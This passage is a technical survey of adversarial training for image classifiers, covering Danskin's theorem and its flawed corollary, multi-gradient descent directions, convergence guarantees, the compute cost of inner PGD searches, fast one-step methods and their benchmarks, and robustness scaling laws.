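Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in an appendix. They argued that a small enough step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. Their proof takes $h$ to be the gradient at the maximiser found. The term for that maximiser in Danskin's formula is $h^\top h$, which is positive, so the maximum is positive too. The worst-case loss therefore rises along $h$, and they conclude that it falls along $-h$.

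That last step is wrong. The slope in Danskin's theorem is one-sided, and at a corner a function can rise in both directions, as $|x|$ does at zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary and shows that the worst-case loss can go up whatever the learning rate. Cevher, a co-author, gives a small example in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). The weight is a single number $x$, $\delta$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$, and the loss is $x\delta$, so the worst-case loss is $|x|$. At $x = 0$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, so a descent step makes $x$ negative and increases $|x|$.

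In that case $x = 0$ was already the minimum, so no step could have helped. With two weights, a step against one point's gradient can raise the worst-case loss even when a step in another direction would lower it. Suppose two points in the perturbation set tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, and both losses are linear in the weights nearby. A step of size $\eta$ against the first gradient moves the weights by $(-\eta, -\eta)$. The loss at the first point falls by $2\eta$. The loss at the second point changes by $(-2)(-\eta) + (1)(-\eta) = \eta$, so the worst-case loss rises by $\eta$. Moving the weights by $(0, -\eta)$ instead would have lowered both losses by $\eta$.

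### Combining several worst points

Latorre and colleagues proposed a correction called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses the gradients at several maximisers. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the recipe. The program runs PGD from $M$ starting points, computes the weight gradients $g_1, \dots, g_M$ at the results, and looks for the shortest vector that it can make by averaging them:

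$$g^* = \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m g_m, \quad \text{with } a_m \ge 0,\ \sum_m a_m = 1 \text{ and } \|g^*\|_2 \text{ as small as possible}$$

It then moves the weights along $-g^*/\|g^*\|_2$. In the example, the averages of the two gradients have the form $(3a - 2,\ 1)$. The shortest is $(0, 1)$, at $a = 2/3$, and a small step against it lowers both losses. This works in general because every $g_m$ has a dot product of at least $\|g^*\|_2^2$ with the shortest average, so a small step lowers the loss at all the tied points. If the shortest average is zero, as for $|x|$ at zero, no direction lowers all the losses to first order.

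The guarantee depends on the $M$ searches finding the relevant maximisers. If they all converge to the same one, DDi differs from ordinary adversarial training only in step length, and the extra searches bring no benefit.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that DDi raised robust accuracy faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. These networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, as the theory assumes. ReLU breaks the assumption of a continuous gradient, and batch normalisation makes each image's loss depend on the other images in the batch, so the worst-case loss can no longer be found by searching separately for each image. With ReLU and batch normalisation, which most image networks of the period used, PGD training still did better than DDi. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this.

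DDi can also make text classifiers overconfident. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* used it to train DeBERTa, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The search altered the numerical vectors that represent words. On reviews altered by a word-substitution attack, the trained model gave its chosen label an average probability of 99.91%. Without the division by $\|g^*\|_2$, the average was 86.16%, and clean accuracy was about the same (88.2% against 87.9%). The same division produced the same overconfidence in a model that had never trained on altered inputs, so the choice of direction wasn't responsible. Overconfidence disrupts the attack's search and can make a model look more robust than it is, much as vanishing gradients did in the CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein examined. Anyone testing DDi therefore has to rescale the model's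 scores before attacking it.

### Why a false corollary did so little damage

Cevher remarks that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice. The two-gradient example suggests a reason. Let ordinary training continue for three steps with $\eta = 0.1$, always using the gradient at whichever point currently has the higher loss:

| Step | Gradient used | Change in loss, first point | Change in loss, second point | Change in worst-case loss |
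|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

All changes are relative to the start. The first step raises the worst-case loss, but it also makes the second point the worst one, so the next search finds it and the next step corrects the increase. After three steps the weights have moved by $(0, -0.3)$, the same as three steps of 0.1 along DDi's direction. The single-gradient method did the averaging over several steps, with one search per step.

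This behaviour is general if the loss is convex in the weights, meaning that for any fixed input it curves upwards or is straight in every direction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the convex version of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient $g_t$ at any one maximiser is a subgradient: the slope of a straight line or plane that touches $\phi$ at the current weights and lies nowhere above it. For any other weights $\theta'$, one step then satisfies

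$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta'\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|\theta_t - \theta'\|_2^2 \;-\; 2\eta\left(\phi(\theta_t) - \phi(\theta')\right) \;+\; \eta^2\|g_t\|_2^2$$

If $\theta'$ has a lower worst-case loss than the current weights, and $\eta$ is small enough, the step brings the weights closer to $\theta'$, even when it raises the loss. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the inequality is only a plausible explanation of why training works for deep networks.

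A step can raise the worst-case loss even without an exact tie, because the learning rate is not infinitely small. Exact ties are rare. Almost every setting of the weights has a unique worst point, just as a randomly chosen $x$ is almost never exactly zero. But suppose the first point in the example has a loss higher than the second's by a small gap $s$. The step against $(1, 1)$ is then in a descent direction, but it lowers the worst-case loss only if $\eta$ is smaller than $s$. A longer step overshoots the corner and raises it. Such small gaps are probably common. Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks of nearly equal height around each image, and Cevher stresses in seminar slides on Danskin's theorem that searches from different starting points end at different perturbations with similar losses. Training should even create small gaps, because pushing down the highest peak tends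 to level it with the next.

### When the search stops short

The argument so far assumes that the search finds a global maximiser. PGD usually finds only a local one, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem then does not strictly apply, even though training works well against the kind of perturbation used during training.

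The harm from an unfinished search depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss as a function of the input has a single peak with downward curvature of at least $\mu$, and the search stops where the loss is $s$ below its maximum, the point it returns is at most $\sqrt{2s/\mu}$ from the true worst point. The error in the weight gradient is at most a constant times that distance. Squaring this bound gives the term in the convergence theorem of Sinha and colleagues that only more search steps could reduce.

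With several peaks, a small shortfall in height no longer guarantees a small error in the gradient. The two tied points in the example have the same loss, but their gradients point in quite different directions. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also describes how a point that isn't optimal can give a weight gradient of zero, which stops training. Suppose there is one weight $\theta$, and the perturbation set has two peaks, with heights $\theta^2$ and $1 + \theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the second peak is the worst point, and lowering $\theta$ would reduce it. If the search climbs the first peak instead, the gradient there is zero, so $\theta$ doesn't change and the worst-case loss stays at 1.

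Mądry and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for local maxima. They restrict the perturbation set to a region where the found point has the highest loss. Danskin's theorem holds inside that region, so, barring ties, the outer step lowers the loss on the altered image that the search found. They also report that the loss at the found points fell steadily throughout training on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

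A falling loss at the found points is good evidence of a lower worst-case loss only if the search is strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained the larger of their CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images but none of the PGD-altered ones. Training had lowered the loss at points a single step could reach but left the worst-case loss very high. The network trained with seven-step PGD held up much better under a longer search, losing only about four percentage points of robust accuracy when the attack went from seven steps to 20.

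### Measuring how finished a search is

Loss alone doesn't reveal whether a search has more climbing to do. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a criterion that does. At a candidate point $x'$ in the box around $x$, let $u$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The criterion is the largest further rise that a linear approximation at $x'$ would predict:

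$$c(x') = \max_{z \text{ in the box}} (z - x')^\top u = \epsilon\|u\|_1 - (x' - x)^\top u$$

$c$ is never negative. It is zero when the gradient is zero, or when every pixel with a nonzero gradient is already at the edge of the box in the direction that raises the loss. In the two-input example, the clean point $(1, 1)$ has $c = 0.25 \times 0.807 = 0.20$. At the corner $(0.75, 1.25)$, the gradient is $(-0.876, 0.438)$, so both terms equal 0.33 and $c$ is zero.

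If the loss has downward curvature of at least $\mu$ in the input, the squared distance from $x'$ to the true worst point is at most $c/\mu$. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ weight updates, down to a floor proportional to $c$. A program can compute $c$ at every step because, unlike the gap $s$, it doesn't require knowing the peak's height. They also found that finishing the search well matters mainly late in training, and designed a schedule that starts with a loose threshold on $c$ and tightens it.

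The criterion can be misleading on a real network. It is zero at every local maximum, so a value of zero doesn't show whether the search found the highest one. It is also close to zero wherever the network's overconfidence makes the gradient very small, even at a starting point from which PGD has not moved.

### Guarantees for alternating steps

Another line of theory drops the requirement that the inner search finish before each weight update. In gradient descent-ascent, the input change and the weights take turns, one step each, and the input change carries over from one turn to the next. The two step sizes then matter a great deal. Take

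$$f(\theta, \delta) = -2\theta^2 + 3\theta\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$$

with $\delta$ unrestricted. For a given $\theta$ the worst $\delta$ is $3\theta$, which gives a worst-case loss of $2.5\,\theta^2$, so the right answer is $\theta = 0$. But with $\delta$ held fixed, $f$ curves downwards in $\theta$, and descent runs away from zero until $\delta$ catches up. If both variables update together with steps of 0.01, they spiral outwards, growing by about 1.5% per step. If the ascent step is 0.1 and the descent step stays at 0.01, they spiral inwards, shrinking by about 2.8% per step.

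Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020) proved rates in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* for functions that can have any smooth shape in the weights but must be concave in the other variable. Let $\tau$ be the target size for the gradient of the worst-case loss, and let $\kappa$ be the smoothness constant divided by the minimum downward curvature $\mu$.

| Shape in the variable that ascends | Steps needed, exact gradients | Steps needed, noisy gradients | Ratio of ascent step to descent step, exact gradients |
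|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | $\kappa^2/\tau^2$ | $\kappa^3/\tau^4$ | about $\kappa^2$ |
| Concave only | $1/\tau^6$ | $1/\tau^8$ | about $1/\tau^4$ |

The table leaves out constants. In the second row, $\phi$ may have corners, so the guarantee is that the weights are near a point where the worst-case loss is almost flat. Halving $\tau$ takes four times as many steps in the best case and 256 times as many in the worst. The large step-size ratios mean that the weights must move slowly enough for the ascent to keep up. PGD training gets a similar effect by taking several ascent steps for each weight update, though it restarts the search for each update.

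None of these rates applies to deep networks, because their loss is not concave in the input and, with ReLU, is not smooth either. The quantities in the rates still help explain why adversarial training is slower than ERM. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) found that large perturbation budgets scatter the gradients and slow convergence, and that periodically raising and lowering the learning rate helps. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* found that adversarial training produces larger and noisier weight gradients than ERM, which hinders gradient descent with momentum, the usual method for the outer step. It proposes limiting how much each example can contribute to the batch's average gradient.

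Giving each side more computation does not necessarily help. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a version in which the attacker and the classifier take turns responding perfectly to each other's last move. They prove that this may never converge, even for a linear classifier. For example, an input feature might average $+0.1$ for one class and $-0.1$ for the other, with $\epsilon$ at 0.25. The attacker shifts the feature past zero, so it points to the wrong class, and the classifier retrains and reverses the sign of its weight. The attacker's best move is then the opposite shift, and the classifier reverses the sign again. A weight of zero would end the cycle, and Balcan and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one such stable solution, which is robust.

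### Very wide networks

There are theoretical results about training as a whole for networks with an enormous number of units per layer. Such a network can fit its data while each weight moves only a tiny distance from its random starting value. Over such distances, the network's output is almost linear in the weights, so the loss for each fixed input is almost convex in them. The inequality for convex losses then holds approximately, and the average loss at the found points can't end up much above the lowest worst-case loss achievable with weights close to their starting values.

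*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai et al., 2019) used this approach. Its guarantee compares the loss under the attack used in training with the best achievable worst-case loss, so a weak attack gives a weak guarantee. The guarantee also requires an unusual activation function and a network width that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis et al., 2020) reduced the required width to polynomial and proved that two-layer ReLU networks converge to a low robust training loss when the data points are far enough apart.

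Practical networks are deeper and far narrower than those in the theory, and their weights move far from their initial values during training. Wider networks do seem to do better, as the theory suggests. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on PGD examples fell as they enlarged their networks. A very small network trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same network worked. On CIFAR-10, a tenfold increase in the number of filters raised robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8% and clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%.

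### Large constant steps in logistic regression

Most of these proofs require small learning rates, but people who train networks use large ones. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) analyse full-batch gradient descent with any constant step size $\eta$. Their main results are for logistic regression under the max norm, where a formula gives the worst-case loss exactly, so there is no inner search that could miss it. They assume that some linear classifier correctly classifies every allowed version of every training example.

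On such data, the loss can always fall further if the weights grow, so the weights never settle. Their direction does. It converges to the robust maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest worst-case margin in the training set as large as possible for weights of a given length. After $t$ steps the distance to it is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln \ln t}{\ln t}$$

Earlier work by Li and colleagues had a slower rate, $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$, and needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of inputs.

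The new rate is still extremely slow, and Feng and Paudice show that it can't be improved in general. Their example has two points of the same class, $(1/2,\ 1/4)$ and $(1/2,\ 1/2)$, with $\epsilon = 1/4$. Once the weights are positive, the worst versions of these points are $(1/4,\ 0)$ and $(1/4,\ 1/4)$. The best direction is $(1, 0)$, because the second weight doesn't affect the first point's margin. But training on the second point keeps increasing that weight, by less and less as the margins grow, so the first weight grows like $4 \ln t$ and the second like $4 \ln \ln t$. The ratio of the second weight to the first gives the rate above. It equals 0.28 after a thousand steps, 0.19 after a million and 0.12 after a trillion.

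### Convergence without a common deadline

The worst-case loss falls roughly like $1/t$ on any given dataset. But Feng and Paudice also prove that for any $\epsilon$ below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps $T$, there is a dataset, which may depend on $T$, where the loss after $T$ steps is still above a constant that depends only on $\epsilon$, whatever the step size.

The dataset has a single example. Its first input is 2, and it has $q^2$ more inputs of size $1/q$, where $q = 4T^2$. For $T = 100$, that makes 1.6 billion inputs of 0.000025 each. With $\epsilon = 1$, the attacker can easily reverse all of the small inputs, so a robust classifier should ignore them and use only the first input.

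Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero. The first step gives the first input a weight of $\eta$ and each small input a weight of $0.0000125\,\eta$. The absolute values of the small weights add up to $20{,}000\,\eta$, and the attacker can reduce the margin by $\epsilon$ times this sum. With $\eta = 1$, the loss rises from 0.69 to about 20,000. The next step pushes each small weight down by almost 1, far past zero, and the loss reaches about 1.6 billion. The following step pushes them back up. A very small step size keeps the loss from growing like this, but then the first weight hardly grows in 100 steps and the loss stays near its starting value.

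These two results are compatible because the constant in the $1/t$ bound depends on the dataset. For example, for each fixed $T$, the curve $\min(1,\ T/t)$ falls to zero as $t$ grows. But at any time $t$, the curve with $T = t$ is still at 1, so there is no time by which all the curves are low. Similarly, training eventually reaches a low loss on each of Feng and Paudice's datasets, but however long it runs, some dataset needs longer. The number of inputs also grows with $T$, so their theorem doesn't rule out a rate that depends on the number of inputs.

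Ordinary logistic regression does not have this difficulty. Feng and Paudice cite proofs that gradient descent reaches a loss of about $1/T$ in $T$ steps with a small constant step size, and about $1/T^2$ with a large one chosen to suit $T$. With a large step size, the loss may rise and fall at first, but after some point it falls at every step. On the adversarial datasets above, the loss rises at infinitely many steps, even though it tends to zero. Some of these rises start from weights where the worst point is unique, so the negative gradient is a descent direction, but the step overshoots the corner in the loss.

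### Sharpness during training

Feng and Paudice measured sharpness in neural networks. Sharpness is the strongest upward curvature of the training loss in any direction of the weights, and it limits the step size $\eta$. On a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the steps diverge once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that ordinary full-batch training raises the sharpness to about $2/\eta$ and then keeps it near that value, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

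In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, sharpness also rose at first, but it then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below $2/\eta$. Feng and Paudice saw this in four types of network, including a vision transformer, with FGSM and with attacks under the Euclidean norm. When they replaced the adversarial changes with small random changes to the images at every step, the sharpness curve resembled that of ordinary training, so constantly changing the training data doesn't by itself explain the decline. The experiments used full batches and a squared-error loss, whereas most adversarial training uses small batches and cross-entropy.

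They also proved a version of the effect in a toy problem with one weight $y$ and one further parameter $x$, where the loss depends on $(x + \delta)y$ and the attacker chooses $\delta$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Without an attacker, any point with $x = 0$ or $y = 0$ is a minimum, and training from a suitable starting point ends at one with sharpness just below $2/\eta$. With an attacker, only points with $y = 0$ are minima, because for any other $y$ some $\delta$ makes the product nonzero. The sharpness at these points is $(|x| + \epsilon)^2$, and training ends at a small $x$, so the final sharpness is of order $\eta + \epsilon^2$. For $\eta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is of order 0.02, while the edge of stability, $2/\eta$, is 200.

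In ordinary training, sharpness this far below $2/\eta$ would mean the next step won't raise the loss. In the network experiments it guarantees less, because Feng and Paudice computed it with the altered images held fixed, as is standard. A step can lower the loss on all of those images and still raise the worst-case loss if another point in the perturbation set becomes the worst one.

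## What does the inner loop cost, and what makes it cheaper?

Each ascent step in the inner search takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and all the steps come before the weights are updated. The usual rule, given in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), is that training with $K$ ascent steps takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. FGSM training, which uses one step, therefore takes about twice as much computation, and training with a ten-step search takes about eleven times as much. An earlier group needed 128 graphics processors (GPUs) running together to train against a 30-step search on ImageNet.

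### Why measured costs differ from the rule

The rule counts every pass as equal. In ordinary training, the backward pass computes two gradients in each layer, one for the layer's weights and one for its input, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass. If a forward pass takes one unit of work, an ordinary weight update takes three. The inner search holds the weights fixed and needs only the input gradients, so an ascent step takes two units. With $K$ ascent steps, adversarial training takes $(2K+3)/3$ times as much work as ordinary training, or about 7.7 times as much for ten steps. If a program also computes the weight gradients during the search and discards them, each step takes three units and the ratio is again $K+1$.

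The outer loss also adds computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) count the operations for ten-step TRADES, with one forward pass as one unit. The search takes 20 units, and the model's prediction on the clean image takes one more. The outer loss then needs two forward passes, on the clean and altered images, and a backward pass through both, which takes four units. The total is 27 units, nine times an ordinary update.

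Running times from Shafahi and colleagues fall between the two counts:

| PGD training | $K+1$ rule | $(2K+3)/3$ | Measured time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two steps | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, seven steps | 8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, seven steps | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Clock time also includes loading the images and updating the weights, which neither count covers. These steps take the same time however long the search is, so they lower the ratio.

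### One backward pass for two updates

In PGD training, the backward pass that updates the weights goes almost all the way to the input. One more small calculation at the first layer would also give the input gradient. Shafahi and colleagues use that gradient for the next ascent step, so a single backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the input. They call the method free adversarial training.

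A single pass gives an image only one ascent step. They therefore train on the same batch $m$ times in a row, and divide the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by $m$ to keep the total number of weight updates the same:

```
delta = 0
for each batch of inputs x with labels y:
    repeat m times:
        run one forward and one backward pass on loss(x + delta, y)
        move the weights downhill, using the weight gradient
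        delta = delta + eps * sign(input gradient)
        clip every entry of delta to between -eps and eps
    keep delta as the starting point for the next batch
```

This is close to the gradient descent-ascent of the previous section, but the search is coarse. Each step has the full size $\epsilon$, so every entry of delta is $-\epsilon$, 0 or $\epsilon$. The first update on a new batch uses changes found for other images, and these changes are probably not much better than noise.

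The method still worked well on CIFAR-10, where Shafahi and colleagues measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD at $\epsilon = 8$:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, $m=4$ | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, $m=10$ | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
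| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With $m=8$, Free training took one seventh as long as seven-step PGD training and produced a model that was about as robust, with clean accuracy 1.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, its model was more robust than the one from seven-step PGD training and had higher clean accuracy.

ImageNet was harder. At $\epsilon = 4$, a ResNet-50 trained with two-step PGD reached 64.1% clean and 36.3% robust accuracy in 10,435 minutes. Free training reached 60.2% and 31.8% in 3,016 minutes on a single workstation with four GPUs. It was about four points worse on each measure, even though two-step PGD is a weak search. Shafahi and colleagues recovered most of the robust accuracy by using Free training on a deeper network, ResNet-152, which reached 36.0%. This took about 2.4 times as long as Free training on the ResNet-50, but still less time than two-step PGD training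 on the ResNet-50.

Repeating a batch can itself reduce accuracy. If the most useful images of one class all came in the first few batches, the network could forget them during the rest of the epoch. Shafahi and colleagues isolated the effect of repetition by repeating batches in ordinary training. Accuracy dropped sharply for large $m$, but at $m=16$ it was still above the clean accuracy of the PGD-trained networks. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) avoids the problem by carrying gradient information from one epoch to the next instead of repeating batches.

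Batch normalisation also complicates sharing a backward pass. Simply adding a shared pass to AdvProp made training unstable, according to *Fast AdvProp*, probably because the search normalised with running averages while the weight update used the current batch's statistics. Using batch statistics for both made training accuracy implausibly high, because the network could use information from the rest of the batch to identify labels. Shuffling the images into different groups between the search and the update stopped this leak.

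Free training remains in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts it for all its adversarially trained models.

### One step from a random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to FGSM and added PGD's random start. The random start needs no extra pass through the network, so an update still takes about twice the computation of one in ordinary training.

"Fast is better than free" trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy against PGD in six minutes, and an ImageNet network to 43% at $\epsilon = 2$ in 12 hours. Free training took 10 and 50 hours to reach the same levels.

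The hundredfold speedup on CIFAR-10 came from making far fewer updates and running each one faster, not from the one-step search, which needs two forward and two backward passes per update with random-start FGSM, twice as many as Free. Wong and colleagues used standard methods to save this time, several of them from entries to DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. Most of those methods would also speed up PGD training, so the six-minute training time reflects how wasteful earlier training schedules were more than how much compute a search takes.

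During one-step training, a model can also suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting, and most later one-step methods are designed to prevent it.

### Starting where the last search stopped

PGD training starts each search from a random point, but if the network changes slowly, the result of the last search on the same image should be a better starting point. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes several methods built on this idea. One of them, FGSM-PGI, stores the perturbations found in earlier epochs and takes a single step from them. Each image therefore gets many ascent steps over training, though each step is computed with slightly different weights.

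Saving computation this way takes more memory. A change to a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 entries, so storing one for each of 100,000 images takes 4.9 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. For the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, it would take about 770 gigabytes. A variant called FGSM-UAP avoids this by storing a few changes that each work on many images.

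Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) go further in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* and never restart the search, so the altered inputs and the weights evolve together throughout training. Their method penalises the size of each change, as in the penalised search, but increases the penalty weight while the change is over the limit and decreases it while the change is under. This replaces projection back to the perturbation set. Their convergence proof assumes a loss that is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the input change, so for deep networks the support for the method is experimental.

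### Fewer searches and shorter passes

A trainer can also search on only some of the images. If a $K$-step search runs on a fraction $q$ of them, the $K+1$ rule becomes $1 + qK$, so ten steps on a fifth of the images take three times as much computation as ordinary training instead of eleven. *Fast AdvProp* combines this with a shared backward pass. An attacked image then takes two forward and backward passes, compared with one for a clean image, so attacking a fifth of the images would add only 20% to the computation. Attacking fewer images suits AdvProp, which aims at clean accuracy, but it is riskier for a trainer who wants robust accuracy.

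The number of search steps can also vary during training. For example, Wang, Ma and colleagues' schedule uses fewer steps in the early epochs.

Another method, YOPO, reduces the computation in each ascent step. It confines most of the search to the network's first layer, the only one that receives the input directly, and runs full passes through the network only occasionally. Shafahi and colleagues compared YOPO's best published CIFAR-10 result with Free training on the same architecture and found nearly equal robust accuracy, 47.98% for YOPO and 48.03% for Free training.

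*SORA*, the one-step method from 2026, uses the same otherwise unused input gradient as Free training, but without repeating batches. It compares the gradient at the altered image with the direction of the step that led there. If the two directions are similar, the loss rises nearly in a straight line along the step, and the next batch can use longer steps; otherwise, the steps get shorter. The comparison adds almost no computation, because the weight update already requires the backward pass that produces this gradient.

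You and Lee leave the search alone and change the outer loss. Let $f$ be the list of class scores on the clean image, and let $d$ be the change in those scores when the search alters the image. They replace the loss on the altered image with

$$\text{loss}(f) + d^\top \nabla_f\,\text{loss}(f) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|d\|_2^2$$

The formula's value is never smaller than the loss on the altered image. In the two-input example, suppose the model gives the true label a score of 1 and the other label a score of 0. The search lowers the first score by 0.75, and the formula gives $0.313 + 0.202 + 0.141 = 0.656$, while the actual loss is 0.576. The extra terms penalise any large change in the scores, which You and Lee say makes the loss surface smoother and improves the robustness of existing fast methods with little extra training time. But the formula bounds the loss only at the point the search found,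 which may not be the worst one.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Most of these methods come with favourable comparisons, but the comparisons use different networks, schedules and datasets. Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than 20 of them for *FastAT Benchmark*, published in April 2026. Every method trains the same small network for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and random crops and flips, and without any extra data. Each runs with three random seeds. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 include:

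| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 |
| NuAT (one step, penalty on inconsistent predictions) | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| LIET (one step, removes label information) | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI (one step from stored changes) | 79.72% | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 |
| FGSM-UAP (one step from shared changes) | 80.61% | 49.44% ± 0.14 | 2,552 |
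| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 |

LIET tries to remove information about the true label during training, which addresses the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in FGSM. It comes within half a point of the best PGD result while taking 37% as long.

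Pan and Yao's conclusion that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training depends on which PGD result they are compared with. The one-step methods all use weight averaging, which tests a running average of the weights instead of their final values. Weight averaging raises PGD training's score by six points and adds almost no computation. When PGD training uses it too, no one-step method scores higher on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, LIET scores 19.88% and PGD training 19.77%, a difference within the variation between seeds.

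Reducing computation can also lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, LIET nearly matches averaged PGD training under AutoAttack (26.64% against 26.90%), but its clean accuracy is lower (50.5% against 57.6%). Rankings can also change between datasets. NuAT ranks second on CIFAR-10, but its 14.41% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 is one of the worst results there. FGSM-PGI does well on all three datasets, but it needs 18.6 gigabytes of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 for LIET.

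The large spread for random-start FGSM comes from runs that failed badly. Another method, ELLE, had an even larger spread (32.46% ± 25.27), consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. The benchmark understates such failures because it tests the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a run that collapses late is scored on a checkpoint from before the collapse. Pan and Yao helped develop both LIET and FGSM-UAP, so an independent replication would be useful.

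The paper doesn't report how many steps its PGD training uses. The training takes 3.5 times as long as FGSM training, which suggests six or seven steps by the counts above. The true number could be higher, because both times include fixed work such as loading images, which lowers the ratio. Without the number of steps, readers can't tell how much robustness each extra step added.

The benchmark also covers only networks about the size of ResNet-18, with roughly 11 million weights. It includes no vision transformers, wide networks or full-size ImageNet photographs. A search that needs less compute would save the most money in those cases, but the benchmark doesn't show whether one-step training stays stable there.

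### What more computation buys

At the other extreme, Bartoldson and colleagues used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations in 2024 to train their largest network, which had 366 million weights. It trained on 500 million images, nearly all generated by other models, with a ten-step search on each. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about three points above the previous record, and 93.68% on clean images.

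They first trained more than 200 smaller combinations of network and dataset to find out how robustness depends on size. If $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images, the operations needed are about $7822\,ND$. The usual estimate for language models is $6ND$, with $D$ counting words or parts of words. The figure is so much larger here because of the ten-step search, and because a convolutional layer applies each weight at many positions in the image. For images of perfect quality, they fitted the loss as

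$$\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

This loss is the TRADES objective on test images. The formula implies that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate as computation increases. The previous record was set with too large a network and too few images. With the same computation, a network less than a third of the size scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher.

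The formula also implies that reducing the inner loop's computation would achieve little by itself. When $N$ and $D$ grow in the best proportion, the first two terms shrink in proportion to computation to the power −0.117, so ten times as much computation reduces them by only 24%. If the search needed no computation but stayed as strong, the same total computation would allow nine times as much training. According to the fitted formula, this would raise robust accuracy about two points above the 2024 record.

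The constant 0.48 doesn't shrink. Bartoldson and colleagues used a straight-line fit to convert loss to accuracy. It maps a loss of 0.48 to 90% accuracy, the predicted ceiling with perfect generated images. With images as good as their best, the predicted ceiling is about 84%. They estimated that reaching human performance, which they put at around 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of the time.

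They got the human figure by having three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming people would label all the other images correctly. They judged that 727 of the 2,629 no longer showed the labelled object clearly, if at all. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the perturbation set, which at $\epsilon = 8$ allows some changes that alter what the picture shows, and no amount of computation would remove that part.

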